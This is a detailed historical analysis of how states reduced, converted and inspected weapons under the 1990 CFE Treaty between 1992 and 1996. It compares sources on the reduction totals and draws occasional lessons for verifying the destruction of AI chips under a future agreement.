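The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reclassification* (1990) applied to combat-capable two-seat trainers. It let a state disarm up to 550 of them, including at most 130 MiG-25Us, and reclassify them as unarmed trainers. Seven models qualified, all Soviet-made, and the parties could not extend the list. The allowance was large for the Eastern group, which had to reduce its combat aircraft by 1,572. The NATO states chose not to reclassify any aircraft.

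To disarm a trainer aircraft, technicians removed its weapon mounts, controls for arming and firing, aiming equipment, and systems for electronic warfare and reconnaissance. They also removed the related wiring, or cut sections out of it if they could not remove it all. At least 42 days before disarming the first aircraft of a model, the state had to send the other parties a diagram of its weapon systems, a list of the components to be removed, and photographs of each component's position before and after removal.

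The state then certified that the aircraft was unarmed, and the other parties could inspect it. Inspectors could look into the cockpit and ask for panels to be removed. States could not refuse these inspections, and there was no quota on them, according to an *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the inspection protocol. If no party raised a doubt within 30 days of the final notification, the aircraft was no longer counted, but it remained subject to reporting and inspection.

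The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Categorisation of Combat Helicopters* (1990) similarly allowed states to recategorise multi-purpose attack helicopters as combat support helicopters. Technicians removed the mounts and aiming systems for guided weapons, including the wiring, but left guns and unguided rockets in place. Each helicopter had to have its maker's serial number stamped into a main part of the airframe so that inspectors could tell it from an armed one of the same type.

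This protocol sets no numerical limit on recategorisation, but it excludes helicopters designed specifically for attack, such as the American Apache and Soviet Mi-24. The Soviet Union obtained one exception, under which up to 100 Mi-24s equipped for reconnaissance, spotting or taking chemical, biological and radiological samples did not count towards the ceilings.

A workshop could reverse these changes more easily than it could rebuild a severed hull. The parties accepted that and relied on continued inspection, so the arrangement could last only as long as the inspections did.

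### The MT-LB exception

The largest exemption of this kind, in a footnote, covered the MT-LB, a light, tracked Soviet vehicle that can carry infantry or tow a gun. Under the *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990), a state could remove an MT-LB from the count by taking out the infantry seats on the left side and welding ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points, so that the vehicle could no longer carry a squad. Workers could do this anywhere, not just at a reduction site.

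*Article XXII*, part of the US commentary, describes the bargain behind the footnote. The Soviet Union at first insisted that the treaty should not cover the MT-LB at all, because it used most of its MT-LBs to tow anti-tank guns that the treaty did not limit. NATO accepted a Soviet proposal to modify the towing vehicles, and in return the Soviet Union agreed to count the rest as armoured combat vehicles.

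At signature, the Soviet Union declared that only 1,300 of its 10,200 MT-LBs were unmodified. The other 8,900 therefore did not count towards its ceiling or its reduction liability. That was almost three times the number of armoured vehicles it could convert under Section VIII. According to the commentary, the modification was as effective as the changes to many of NATO's own exempt vehicles. That may be true of troop-carrying capacity, but seats and welds are much easier to restore than a missing roof. The exemption is better understood as an agreement about the vehicle's purpose than as a way of disarming it.

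### How many vehicles states converted

Photographs from the reduction period show a vehicle rebuilt for non-military use and a Bulgarian tank prepared for static display, so the parties made some use of both options, though it is unclear how much. *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements* (Wallner, 1997) gives the number of items reduced by November 1995 in each class of weapon, including 18,295 tanks and 17,435 armoured combat vehicles, but does not separate conversion from destruction.

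National totals have the same gap. The Belarus Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Conventional Arms Control and Confidence- Security-Building Measures* lists the country's reductions as 1,773 tanks, 1,341 armoured vehicles and 130 aircraft, all destroyed. Belarus may have converted none, or the ministry may have used "destroyed" for every kind of reduction.

No full count of conversions by country is known, nor is any systematic record of what happened to the converted vehicles. The parties should hold much of this information, because each had to notify the others of the conversions it planned and completed. Those notifications would show how many vehicles were converted and for what use, but not whether a converted T-55 spent the following decade working in a quarry or sitting unused.

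## 1992 to 1995: the reduction timetable, the inspections and the results

Article VIII of the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* split the 40-month reduction period, which began on 17 July 1992, into three phases. Each state had to complete at least 25 percent of its reduction liability in every class of weapon by month 16, 60 percent by month 28 and all of it by month 40. A state that owed 1,000 tanks therefore had to reduce 250 by mid-November 1993, another 350 over the next year and the last 400 by mid-November 1995.

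For that state, the minimum pace was about 16 tanks a month in the first phase, 29 in the second and 33 in the third. The slow start gave armies time to open reduction sites and train crews. If a state was in difficulty, the interim targets would also alert the other parties up to two years before the final deadline.

The first 120 days were a baseline period, when inspectors checked what each state had declared. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, part of the US commentary on the treaty, a state could begin reducing weapons during this time at no more than two sites. Over the next three years it could use up to ten sites at once. The ceilings took effect only at month 40, as *Article VI* explains, so until then a state could lawfully exceed them as long as it met the interim targets.

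### Dividing what the Soviet Union owed

The Soviet Union, which had the largest reduction liability, had dissolved before the 40-month reduction period began. The Tashkent agreement of 15 May 1992 divided its equipment among the eight successor states and set a ceiling for each. Three weeks later, at a conference in Oslo, the parties went ahead on the understanding that the successors' reductions would add up to the original Soviet liability.

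When the states exchanged data on 15 December 1992, the sums did not match. *Reduction Years* gives the Soviet liability and the differences, from which the successors' combined declarations follow:

| Class | Soviet liability | Successors' declared liabilities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 7,575 | 5,786 | −1,789 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 9,890 | 9,071 | −819 |
| Artillery | 763 | 831 | +68 |
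| Combat aircraft | 1,461 | 1,862 | +401 |
| Attack helicopters | 0 | 115 | +115 |

These figures leave out some additional cuts that the Soviet Union promised in June 1991, to settle a dispute over equipment it had reassigned to naval infantry and coastal defence units.

Part of the shortfall came from confusion. The new governments were still working out what they had inherited, and none except Russia's had an office with experience of arms-control reporting. But most of the missing tanks and armoured vehicles were linked to the wars in the Caucasus and Moldova. Irregular forces held some of the equipment, and fighting had wrecked more. Departing Russian troops had left behind vehicles fit only for scrap, which nobody wanted to claim.

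Tanks that were held by militias and not declared by any government did not add to any state's reduction liability, but they could still be used in combat. Armenia and Azerbaijan, which were fighting each other, wanted credit for equipment destroyed in battle, but the treaty did not allow this. Both reported that they had nothing to reduce, although their reported holdings exceeded their Tashkent ceilings.

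Two years of talks in the Joint Consultative Group cut the tank shortfall from 1,789 to 539 by November 1994, but the shortfall in armoured vehicles grew from 819 to 1,394. *Reduction Years* describes the overall shortfall as having decreased, which is true of the two categories combined (from 2,608 to 1,933).

### One reduction from start to finish

The treaty's *Protocol on Inspection* set no quota for inspections of reductions. Harahan and Kuhn's *On-Site Inspections Under the CFE Treaty*, the US On-Site Inspection Agency's history of its work under the treaty, describes how the system worked. The Federation of American Scientists hosts the book online.

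An American-led team first inspected a reduction in August 1992, at a repair plant in Wünsdorf, in the former East Germany, where Russian forces were still stationed. The Russians planned to destroy 100 armoured combat vehicles there in 30 days.

A state had to announce its reductions in blocks of 30 to 90 days, with at least 15 days' notice. It told the other parties where the site was, when work would start and finish, how many items of each type it would reduce, by which procedures, and which units they had come from. It also gave a time by which inspectors had to arrive to see the weapons intact.

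On 6 August, Lieutenant Colonel John Pesterfield arrived with a team of Americans, an Italian, a Belgian, a Canadian and a Briton for the opening inspection. They checked and recorded the serial numbers of all 100 vehicles. The protocol also allowed inspectors to put their own marks on the equipment, which would have made it harder to pass off one wreck as another. The team then watched two vehicles being destroyed, a BMP-1 and a BTR-60. According to *U.S. Baseline Reduction Inspections*, a section of the same history, Pesterfield signed his report on 8 August, confirming that two vehicles had been destroyed and 98 remained.

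The team then left. It could have stayed for the whole 30 days, but inspection agencies generally thought staying was a waste of money. At most reduction sites, workers used cutting torches to make the cuts that the treaty prescribed. The host had to record each item's serial number in a register, with the dates when work on it began and ended.

A different team, led by another country, was to visit Wünsdorf later to confirm the other 98. In a closing inspection like this, the team compared the numbers on the severed parts with its own list or the site's register and checked that the cuts were in the right places. The host had to keep the remains available for at least three days after the announced period ended. Within seven days of finishing, it had to notify all parties of what it had reduced and how.

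Inspectors at Wünsdorf watched only 2 of the 100 vehicles being destroyed. They could accept the rest because the damage was visible afterwards and a serial number tied each wreck to a vehicle that someone had seen intact. A method that leaves powder, or fragments with no readable number, would need either a witness to the destruction or some other way to link the remains to the item. This is likely to matter for chips, which are much easier than tanks to break into fragments.

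The inspections were expensive, even with teams coming only at the start and end. NATO states sent 23 teams in the first 120 days, partly because Eastern states were announcing small batches of reductions over 30-day periods. A senior officer at the American agency recommended larger batches over the full 90 days, which would need fewer visits.

### Four American objections

An inspector who thought a state had not followed the rules could record an "ambiguity", a formal objection for governments to settle. American team leaders recorded four ambiguities at reduction sites, all about how states had presented their weapons.

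Lieutenant Colonel Edward Gallagher recorded a dispute in October 1992 at Dąbrowa Górnicza in Poland, where the hosts presented 43 T-55 tanks in pieces. The Americans read the "complete assembly" rule as requiring the parts to be joined together, and Gallagher's inspectors could not tell whether these parts came from 43 tanks or from a store of spares. The Poles replied that dismantled tanks were easier to transport and that a wrecking ball worked better on separate components.

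Both arguments had some force. As far as anyone showed, Poland gained only convenience from the practice, but the American objection would have applied equally to a state that was cheating. Gallagher's team stayed for three days, recorded the components' serial numbers, watched the smashing and confirmed all 43 reductions. Poland later switched to presenting its tanks assembled.

The same disagreement came up again in March 1994 at Nový Jičín in the Czech Republic. Technicians had already taken 15 T-55 tanks apart and started on another 14. The Czechs argued that they still had all the parts on hand, although the parts were no longer assembled.

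The other two objections concerned missing turrets at Trenčín in Slovakia. In September 1993, 6 of 50 OT-64 personnel carriers had none, and Czech escorts said technicians had removed them before the treaty, as part of a programme to modify other vehicles. In November, 10 of 38 OT-62 carriers lacked turrets. The Slovaks said only one model of the OT-62 had ever had a turret, but Gallagher pointed out that the photograph they had exchanged under the treaty showed one. The Joint Consultative Group later added "OT-62, without turret" to the treaty's list of types.

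Inspectors did not always object to missing parts. At Szabadszállás in Hungary, 18 T-34 tanks arrived without breech blocks. The escorts had papers showing that a steelworks had destroyed 86 breech blocks in July 1989, more than a year before the treaty. Gallagher accepted the explanation and noted it as a comment.

The history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists compares the four objections with a total of 110 American reduction missions. However, its annual table lists 5 American-led reduction inspections in the baseline period and 49, 47 and 41 in the next three years, or 142 in all, and no combination of these four figures gives 110.

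The most likely explanation is that a mission was a trip and some trips included more than one inspection. In the baseline period, American teams travelled east 33 times to carry out 44 inspections of bases and other areas, and the table uses the figure of 44. The protocol also let a team go directly from one reduction site to another. Harahan and Kuhn do not confirm this explanation, and their other counts also vary slightly. *Declared Site and Challenge Inspections Continue* gives 45 inspections of declared bases and 6 of other areas for the three reduction years, while the table gives 42 and 8. Whichever total for reduction inspections is used, the four objections arose in only 3 or 4 percent of them.

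Inspections of working military bases caused more trouble. Over the same three years, the American teams recorded seven ambiguities in about 50 of these inspections, all about access. Belarusian and Ukrainian escorts were responsible for six. They typically showed inspectors a site diagram that left out part of the base, then refused to let them into that part.

The difference makes sense because a state presenting a tank for destruction wants an inspector to see it so that the state gets credit, whereas an army has many reasons to keep outsiders away from a storage shed. Under a chip agreement, inspectors would probably also find it much easier to confirm that 10,000 declared chips are scrap than to confirm that the owner has no others.

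### When Eastern teams arrived first

In October 1993, Major Henry Storey took a multinational team to Trenčín to confirm the destruction of 50 OT-64s. He learned on arrival that a Hungarian team had confirmed 44 of them nine days earlier. The Slovaks had then scrapped the remains, as they were entitled to do, so the NATO team had no direct evidence that those vehicles had reached the cutting floor.

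The protocol allowed this. A state had to keep the remains for three days after the announced period unless inspectors from any state had already finished with them, and the treaty did not bar states from inspecting members of their own group. NATO governments had assumed that each group would check the other and be able to confirm all its reductions.

There is no sign that the Hungarians covered for the Slovaks. By 1993 some Eastern states were as interested in their neighbours' armies as in those of most NATO countries, so a Hungarian inspector may well have been as strict as an American one. But NATO had to trust what he reported.

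At a meeting in January 1993, NATO proposed to give Eastern inspectors places on its own teams if their governments would stop leading inspections within their group. It also agreed to share its database of inspection results. The practice did not end at once, as the Trenčín case came nine months later. By November 1995, according to Wallner, 165 Eastern inspectors had joined inspections led by NATO states, and NATO inspectors had taken part in 20 inspections that Eastern states led within their own group.

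A more direct solution would have been to require states to keep the remains until each group had either inspected them or waived its right to inspect. The destroyed tanks would have taken up some storage space, but destroyed chips would take up almost none.

### How many weapons the states reduced

All the parties except Armenia and Azerbaijan met the 25 percent target in November 1993, according to *Chronology*, an appendix to the agency's history. A year later, all but two had reached 60 percent. The parties as a group were ahead of schedule, having reduced about 35,000 weapons by then, or more than 70 percent of the total, according to Wallner's figures. By the end of March 1995, NATO states had completed 90 percent of their reductions and Eastern states 70 percent.

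For the final deadline, there are two sets of totals. Wallner gives exact numbers. *The CFE Treaty*, the closing chapter of the agency's history, gives rounded ones, each with the words "more than". The first column of figures adds the two groups' liabilities at signature:

| Class | Liability at signature | Reduced by November 1995 (Wallner) | Reduced by November 1995 (agency history) |
|---|---|---|---|
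| Battle tanks | 19,140 | 18,295 | over 19,200 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 17,580 | 17,435 | over 18,600 |
| Artillery | 9,287 | 9,349 | over 9,800 |
| Combat aircraft | 1,572 | 2,096 | over 2,200 |
| Attack helicopters | 0 | 249 | over 370 |
| Total | 47,579 | 47,424 | 50,170 |

The history's total of 50,170 is less precise than it looks, because it is the sum of the five rounded figures. It also includes decommissioned weapons, which were not reductions in the treaty's sense. *Article IX*, part of the US commentary, explains that decommissioning a weapon did not lower a state's liability. Decommissioned weapons and late notifications may each account for some of the gap of about 2,700 between the totals, but neither source gives enough detail to tell.

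The sources also disagree about whether the parties had done enough. Wallner estimates that they completed 95 percent of the reductions the treaty required, while according to the history, the two groups exceeded their quotas. Wallner's percentage implies a requirement of about 49,900 weapons, some 2,300 more than the liabilities at signature. The difference may reflect increases in liabilities between signature and entry into force, or the extra naval cuts the Soviet Union had promised. Measured against the signature figure, Wallner's total of 47,424 would be 99.7 percent. The figures support only the conclusion that the parties had made about 47,000 to 50,000 reductions by the deadline, close to the number required.

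A third figure, of more than 58,000, comes from the final document of the parties' first Review Conference in May 1996, quoted in a chapter hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Zellner and Dunay's *When the Past Meets the Future* later gave the same number for the weapons the treaty had eliminated. The conference figure covers six more months, during which late states continued their required reductions and others, such as Poland and Romania, scrapped weapons they no longer wanted.

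That would still be a remarkably fast pace, with an increase of about 10,600 over Wallner's total in six months, compared with about 12,400 in the whole of the final treaty year. Some of the increase may reflect a change in what the parties counted, for instance if they added weapons that Russia had destroyed beyond the Urals, but the conference gave no breakdown. Either way, 58,000 is not the number of weapons reduced within 40 months.

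### Tanks that changed hands

Instead of destroying its surplus weapons, a state could get below its ceiling by giving them to an ally. The NATO states organised such transfers among themselves and called this cascading. According to a table in the history on the Federation of American Scientists site, by the end of 1993 they had settled on transfers of 2,450 tanks, 1,274 armoured combat vehicles and 482 artillery pieces. The United States gave away 1,994 of the tanks: 932 to Turkey, 671 to Greece, 311 to Spain and 80 to Portugal. Germany and the Netherlands supplied the rest.

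When the treaty was signed, the United States was required to cut 1,898 tanks, 375 armoured vehicles and 109 artillery pieces. It eventually destroyed 639 tanks and four howitzers. The tanks were all old M-47s, and nearly all of them were destroyed at a contractor's site in Buccino, Italy.

The American liability moved to the recipients along with the equipment. Turkey was due to receive 1,017 tanks from the United States and Germany, yet it declared 400 fewer in November 1995 than in July 1992. If all of the transfers fell within that period, about 1,400 older tanks left its arsenal. Greece was due 840 and ended the period with 236 fewer than it had at the start. For tanks, then, cascading mostly changed which ones NATO destroyed. The alliance scrapped its oldest tanks and kept its newest, which suited all its members but did little for the Eastern states' security.

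The transfers did, by contrast, save armoured vehicles from destruction. Greece was due to receive 350 and ended with 892 more than it had held in 1992, which was possible because its ceiling was higher than its holdings.

This part of the record most resembles a likely problem with chips. When each country in a larger group has its own ceiling, members have an incentive to transfer good hardware to those still below their ceilings.

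Exporting weapons outside the group was a less clearly lawful way to meet a reduction liability. A sale after signature should not have lowered the number of weapons a state had to reduce, but Wallner reports that several countries got around this by labelling weapons as awaiting export, which made them exempt.

The main safeguard was weak. The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* required a state to explain unusually high exempt numbers in the Joint Consultative Group only if it had reported them in more than two successive yearly exchanges and another party asked. The final deadline came just three years after the baseline, so a state could have nearly finished before anyone was entitled to an answer.

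Russia went further and listed several hundred weapons as due for removal from the treaty area, an exemption the treaty did not contain. Still, the quantities exported from Europe seem to have been small. *Residual Levels*, the history's summary of what remained after the reductions, calls them small but gives no total. Wallner also objected on moral grounds that, because destruction was costly, states had a reason to disarm Europe by arming other regions.

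### Who missed the deadline

On 17 November 1995 the parties said in a joint statement that Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Russia and Ukraine had not met their obligations. The agency's history adds Georgia, which declared no holdings in either 1992 or 1995 and disputed the share of Soviet equipment assigned to it at Tashkent.

Armenia held 65 more armoured combat vehicles than its Tashkent ceiling allowed. Azerbaijan exceeded its ceilings by 615 armoured combat vehicles and 58 artillery pieces. The other parties could not easily check either country's figures, because it was too dangerous to send inspectors into the fighting around Nagorno-Karabakh.

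In November 1995, Belarus still had 548 tanks, 446 armoured vehicles and 88 aircraft to reduce, having suspended work for most of the year over the cost. Its foreign minister put its progress at 70 percent, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Belarus Claims to Achieve 70 Percent of Arms Reduction Targets*. Belarus later gave its total reductions as 3,244 weapons, so if 1,082 remained in November, it had completed about two-thirds of them, close to the minister's figure.

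Ukraine's problem was equipment that it did not control. Shortly before the deadline, Ukrainian officials said in briefings that they expected their own tanks to reach the permitted level within weeks, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine, Complying with CFE, Seeks Withdrawal of Russian Ground Forces*. But they could not reduce the weapons of a Russian coastal defence division and a marine brigade in Crimea. These units belonged to the Black Sea Fleet, which Kyiv and Moscow had not yet divided. The two governments reached an agreement on 25 November, eight days after the deadline.

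Wallner judges that Russia, apart from the same fleet, had met its liability for reductions, although it had breached the treaty's separate limits on forces near its northern and southern borders. Kazakhstan, which declared no weapons in the treaty area, had also warned in September that it would be late, but the joint statement did not name it.

All of these failures were by individual states. Both groups as a whole were below their ceilings in every class, and no party announced that it would leave. Belarus, Ukraine and Russia had told the Joint Consultative Group in advance that they would be late and why. This was a good result for a 40-month programme that began seven months after the largest party, the Soviet Union, broke up.

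### The treaty or the end of the Cold War

Declared holdings in the treaty area fell by 64,854 weapons between July 1992 and November 1995, according to *Residual Levels*. That is about 17,000 more than the parties' reduction obligations at signature, so the treaty's requirements do not explain the whole fall in European armaments.

Much of the excess came from NATO, whose members owed 12,914 reductions but whose holdings fell by 27,372. American holdings fell by 8,128, though the United States destroyed only 643 weapons. It gave others to allies and moved thousands home or to the Gulf, because it no longer needed a large army in Germany. Harahan and Kuhn warn against reading such figures as the treaty's effect, and also attribute Russia's large cuts mainly to economic and political forces. Russia's holdings in the treaty area fell by 41 percent while it could hardly afford to maintain them.

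However, the treaty's ceilings seem to have determined how many tanks Hungary and Poland kept. Hungary cut 510 tanks and in November 1995 declared 835, exactly its ceiling. Poland cut 1,130 and kept 1,720, 10 below its ceiling. If the two countries had been cutting for reasons of their own, they would have had no reason to stop at or so near the limit. The ceilings mattered less for other weapons, since Poland held 634 fewer armoured vehicles than it was allowed.

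The treaty probably had a larger effect on what happened to the surplus. An army that shrinks for lack of money usually stores its old tanks, strips them for parts or sells them, and some return to service when there is money again. The CFE states had to cut theirs up by a deadline, in front of foreign inspectors. Belarus said it would have preferred to sell its surplus tanks, but it resumed destroying them in October 1995 after receiving some foreign assistance.

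The 40-month timetable would be harder to apply to AI chips, because most of the parties kept to it when they wanted smaller armies anyway. Companies and governments that hold AI chips have been buying more every year, so a similar timetable would require them to give up something they still want.

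## 1992 to 1996: the cost of destruction and the easing of the methods

Even governments that wanted smaller armies objected to the cost of destroying their weapons. In August 1992, a month after the parties began applying the CFE Treaty, Lieutenant General Ivan Oleynik, Ukraine's deputy defence minister for armaments, said publicly that the treaty's prescribed methods were too expensive. By his account, destroying one T-54 tank cost Ukraine over 7,000 roubles, and destroying an armoured personnel carrier cost over 4,000. Ukraine had to destroy 2,450 tanks and 2,222 personnel carriers.

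The complaint appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Cost of TLE Reductions* (TLE stands for treaty-limited equipment), a section of the US inspection agency's history. Oleynik's 7,000 roubles were worth well under 100 dollars at that summer's exchange rates, so he may have counted little more than wages and cutting gas.

Germany's costs give a better idea of the full expense. Wallner reports an estimate of more than 100 million marks for the whole German process, and SIPRI (1997) lists 8,586 German reductions. That averages over 11,600 marks per weapon, or roughly 7,000 to 8,000 dollars at the exchange rates of the period. Destroying a weapon could have cost more than this average because, according to Wallner, Germany met a substantial part of its liability by selling or giving weapons to allies.

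In December 1992, Russia, Belarus and Germany joined Ukraine in asking the Joint Consultative Group to consider cheaper methods. Germany's support showed that cost was a concern beyond the impoverished former Soviet states.

### Fewer cuts on a tank

The group discussed the petition until March 1993. In April, Russia invited observers from the other parties to a military base outside St Petersburg, where its warrant officers cut up tanks in a simpler way. They removed the final drive opening on one side of the hull instead of both, and made partial cuts to the gun tube and the turret ring.

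On 11 May the Joint Consultative Group approved these changes and several others. Its decision kept the procedures in the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* and added alternatives to them. For each part of the tank, a crew could now choose any option from either column:

| Part of the tank | Required in 1990 | Alternatives added in May 1993 |
|---|---|---|
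| Breech | Weld the breech block to its ring in two places, or cut one side of the ring | Weld the wedge to the block in two places, or cut a slot along at least half of one side of the block |
| Gun tube | Cut in two within 100 mm of the breech ring | Cut in two within 200 mm, or cut a slot at least 150 mm long within 1,000 mm of the ring |
| Gun pivots | Sever one pivot and its mount | None |
| Turret opening | Remove two sections of the rim, each at least 60 degrees wide | Remove one such section, or cut away the upper part of the hull from the front to the back of the opening |
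| Final drives | Cut out the openings on both sides | Cut out one opening, or cut at least 800 mm out of the middle of the hull, leaving three or more pieces |

A crew that chose the least work would have left a tank with a slot in its gun tube, a disabled breech, one pivot and a sixth of the turret rim missing, and one side of the hull cut open.

That tank still could not fight. Propellant gas would escape through the slot, so the owner would need a new gun tube as well as a new breech. With one final drive missing, the engine could power only one track. But the repair would be easier than under the original rules, because a workshop would have to rebuild one side of the hull instead of two.

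Under the 1990 text, crews removed both final drive openings, so no wreck contained a usable one. With the option to cut only one side, each wreck kept one, and the decision did not specify which side to cut. An owner with one wreck cut on the left and another cut on the right could in principle have taken the intact section from one and welded it into the other. A rule that everyone cut the left side would have prevented this at no extra cost. The 1990 protocol already had such a rule for towed guns, whose pivots crews had to sever on the left.

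The gap probably made little practical difference. The owner would still have needed a gun and a repaired turret, and all the parties had just spent three years trying to get rid of old tanks. The observers at St Petersburg seem to have thought something similar, since the decision required every party's consent.

The May decision made similar changes for armoured combat vehicles, and it let states press them out of shape, which the 1990 text had not allowed. It also relaxed the rules for explosives. Crews no longer had to place each charge at a prescribed point, and they could blow up the hull, turret and gun separately, as long as the blast caused the listed damage. The looser explosives rules had little effect. According to the inspection agency's history, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, explosive demolition did poorly in NATO's tests, and states did not use it because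 it was costly and inefficient.

### Germany's cutting machine

Germany wanted a faster way to destroy lightly armoured vehicles, so it proposed a large machine that cut and crushed them. The inspection agency's history calls the machine a compactor, while its users nicknamed it the "cheese slicer" or "cookie cutter".

The Joint Consultative Group (1993) approved the German method on 29 June. A crew put the whole vehicle, including any turret and gun, into a machine that had to reduce it to pieces no larger than 500 by 500 by 1,000 millimetres. This did more damage than the signed text required, since the 1990 procedure for cutting up a tracked personnel carrier left most of the hull in one piece. It also saved money because the machine replaced skilled cutting.

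But the machine made inspection harder, because inspectors might not find a readable serial number among the fragments. The parties therefore gave up their right to record serial numbers after the vehicles were destroyed. In exchange, inspectors could watch continuously whenever the machine was running.

Germany and any other state using the machine also had to accept conditions that made this surveillance practical. The state had to announce when it would use the machine. If it planned to use other methods in the same reporting period, it had to schedule the machine for the beginning or end, presumably so that inspectors did not have to stay throughout. It also received no payment for the cost of inspecting this work, although the parties had agreed in 1991 on how to share inspection costs.

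This is the treaty's closest parallel to shredding AI chips. The June decision shows that in return for giving up the serial numbers, the parties wanted advance notice of the dates and inspectors present during the work.

### Poland's wrecking ball and other changes for artillery

Poland preferred to smash its surplus weapons. Workers lifted an eight-ton steel ball with a crane and dropped it on each weapon until the required damage appeared. Colonel Stanislaw Malinowski, who directed the Polish Verification Centre, called the method "not very costly" but "very efficient". The pad under the weapon was the difficult part. An ordinary surface broke after three or four drops, he said, so Poland developed and patented a tougher material.

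The 1990 protocol allowed smashing for tanks, armoured vehicles and self-propelled guns, but not for towed guns. Poland proposed allowing it for towed guns too. The inspection agency's history dates the approval to 1993, but the Joint Consultative Group (1994) adopted the decision on 8 March 1994.

Under the new procedure, the ball had to crack or bend the gun tube and visibly deform the breech. It also had to ruin the joint between the two, one of the pivots, and the trails that brace the gun on the ground. The drafters seem to have taken most of these requirements from the existing rules for blowing up towed guns. The main weakness was that inspectors had to judge by eye whether the damage was enough, as they already did for smashed tanks. But a gun with all five kinds of damage would have been at least as hard to repair as one cut up under the original rules.

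On 24 May 1994 the Joint Consultative Group (1994) extended the Russian approach of partial cuts to artillery, a decision that is harder to defend. In 1990 the negotiators had required crews to cut a gun tube within 100 millimetres of the breech ring. Crews could now cut it up to 2,000 millimetres away, which might leave that much sound barrel attached to the breech. To disable the breech, they could cut a slot 10 millimetres deep and 150 millimetres long in one of the rails that guide the breech wedge.

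The crew still had to sever one of the pivots and, on a towed gun, the trails, but this combination left much more of the firing mechanism intact than any method in the 1990 text. The negotiators had originally required damage to both tube and breech because armies keep spares. No state is known to have restored a gun cut in this way, but this change probably reduced the margin of safety more than any other change to the methods.

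The parties also relaxed the conversion rules by adding two vehicles to the list of those that states could rebuild for civilian use. In October 1993, the Joint Consultative Group (1993) added the PT-76, a light amphibious tank that the treaty counted as an armoured combat vehicle. The T-34, a Second World War tank, followed in May 1994.

### Credit for weapons that were already wrecks

Armenia and Azerbaijan had wanted credit from the beginning for weapons that fighting or neglect had already ruined. On 14 July 1995, four months before the final deadline, the Joint Consultative Group (1995) agreed to give it under strict conditions.

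The damage had to be irreversible and equivalent to the effect of an approved method. For a tank, this meant a gun that could not fire or be mounted, a hull that could not carry a working turret or was useless altogether, and damage that prevented the owner from fitting an engine or final drive. The owner had to bring the remains to a reduction site, but the parts no longer had to be joined. A team from the other group of states could inspect the remains once per reporting period. If the inspectors thought a wreck was not damaged enough, the owner could damage it further in front of them.

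Each state could claim up to 300 tanks, guns and armoured vehicles and 45 aircraft and helicopters in this way, or 2 percent of its combined ceilings if that was more. The allowance was large for Azerbaijan, whose ceilings for all five classes totalled only 875 weapons. But Azerbaijan seems to have made limited use of it, since SIPRI lists just 126 Azerbaijani reductions by any method up to January 1997. The wrecks were in or near a war zone, where neither the owner nor an inspector could easily reach them.

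### Belarus runs out of money

Cheaper methods did not solve the cost problem for Belarus, a country of 10 million people that had inherited one of the largest shares of the Soviet arsenal. It had to dispose of 3,758 weapons, and its economy collapsed in 1992 and 1993.

In June 1993, a month after the Joint Consultative Group approved the simpler cuts for tanks, senior Belarusian officials warned that the country might still be unable to meet its obligations. In November, they raised the matter with NATO. Belarus was now asking for money instead of easier rules, and it estimated the cost of the whole programme at 33 million dollars, or about 8,800 dollars per weapon, slightly above the German average. At that cost per weapon, the 47,579 reductions that the parties owed at signature would have cost about 420 million dollars.

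Belarus first asked the United States for help from the Nunn-Lugar programme, which paid for the former Soviet states to dismantle nuclear and other weapons. The US government did not respond, because it did not want to set a precedent of paying for all the successor states. Belarus then proposed a voluntary fund to which all the parties could contribute, but only Russia and Ukraine, which also had large surpluses to destroy, actively supported it.

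In March 1994, Belarusian officials said that if the economy did not improve they would have to declare *force majeure*, a legal claim that circumstances beyond a state's control prevent it from meeting an obligation. Later that month, US Defense Secretary William Perry promised $5 million each to Belarus and Ukraine. Belarus's share would have covered only about 15 percent of its cost estimate, but it was enough to keep the work going until the end of the year.

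On 23 February 1995, President Alexander Lukashenko announced that Belarus was suspending all its reductions, calling the cost "economically unjust". According to a Federation of American Scientists account of the country's disarmament, he blamed NATO's encroachment, but the real reason was money. Within days, his deputy foreign minister offered to resume the reductions if funds arrived immediately, which supports that explanation. No funds arrived, and the work stopped for almost eight months.

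Klaus Kinkel, the German foreign minister, visited Minsk in August. (The inspection agency's history wrongly calls him the defence minister.) Sources disagree about what he offered. The history says he made no commitments. However, the Jamestown Foundation's *Belarus Will Comply with CFE Treaty* reports that Lukashenko made resumption conditional on aid that Kinkel had promised, and Wallner also writes that Kinkel gave assurances. Kinkel may have encouraged Lukashenko to expect help without naming a sum.

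By October, Lukashenko was telling journalists that Germany and the United States had promised $230 million, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Belarus Now Set to Resume Conventional Arms Scrapping* reported. This was seven times his own government's estimate for the whole job. Either the figure included other kinds of aid or he was exaggerating. He said Belarus would pay for the work on its own in the meantime, and scrapping resumed on 15 October.

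Belarus missed the November 1995 deadline. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Compliance Roundup*, the Belarusian defence ministry had by then eliminated 1,303 tanks, 1,001 armoured vehicles and 84 aircraft, between 64 and 69 percent of the required reductions in each class. On 17 November, the parties named Belarus among the states that had not complied. Ten days later, Belarus submitted a plan to finish by 26 April 1996, which the Joint Consultative Group quickly approved.

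Belarus missed that date as well. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Belarus Approaches Completion of CFE Arms Cuts*, it reported in March that it had completed all its aircraft reductions, 89 percent of its tank reductions and 91 percent of its personnel carrier reductions. It then promised to finish by the parties' review conference in May but failed again. SIPRI lists its reductions as complete on 1 January 1997, so Belarus finished at most thirteen and a half months late.

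By that time Belarus's liability had fallen from 3,758 weapons to 3,247. SIPRI reports that Belarus had transferred some of its surplus to Bulgaria and Hungary, which probably explains part of the difference. At 8,800 dollars per weapon, having 511 fewer to destroy saved about 4.5 million dollars, nearly as much as the American grant. It is unclear how much foreign money Belarus eventually received.

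### Whether detailed rules invite delay

One could argue from this history that a treaty should not prescribe destruction methods in such detail. If the treaty specifies every cut, a cheaper method that works just as well does not count until all the parties agree to it. A state short of money must then pay for the more expensive method or fall behind on its reductions. The demonstration near St Petersburg supports this view, since the other parties accepted that fewer cuts were enough. Wallner points out that the cost also encouraged states to export weapons instead of destroying them.

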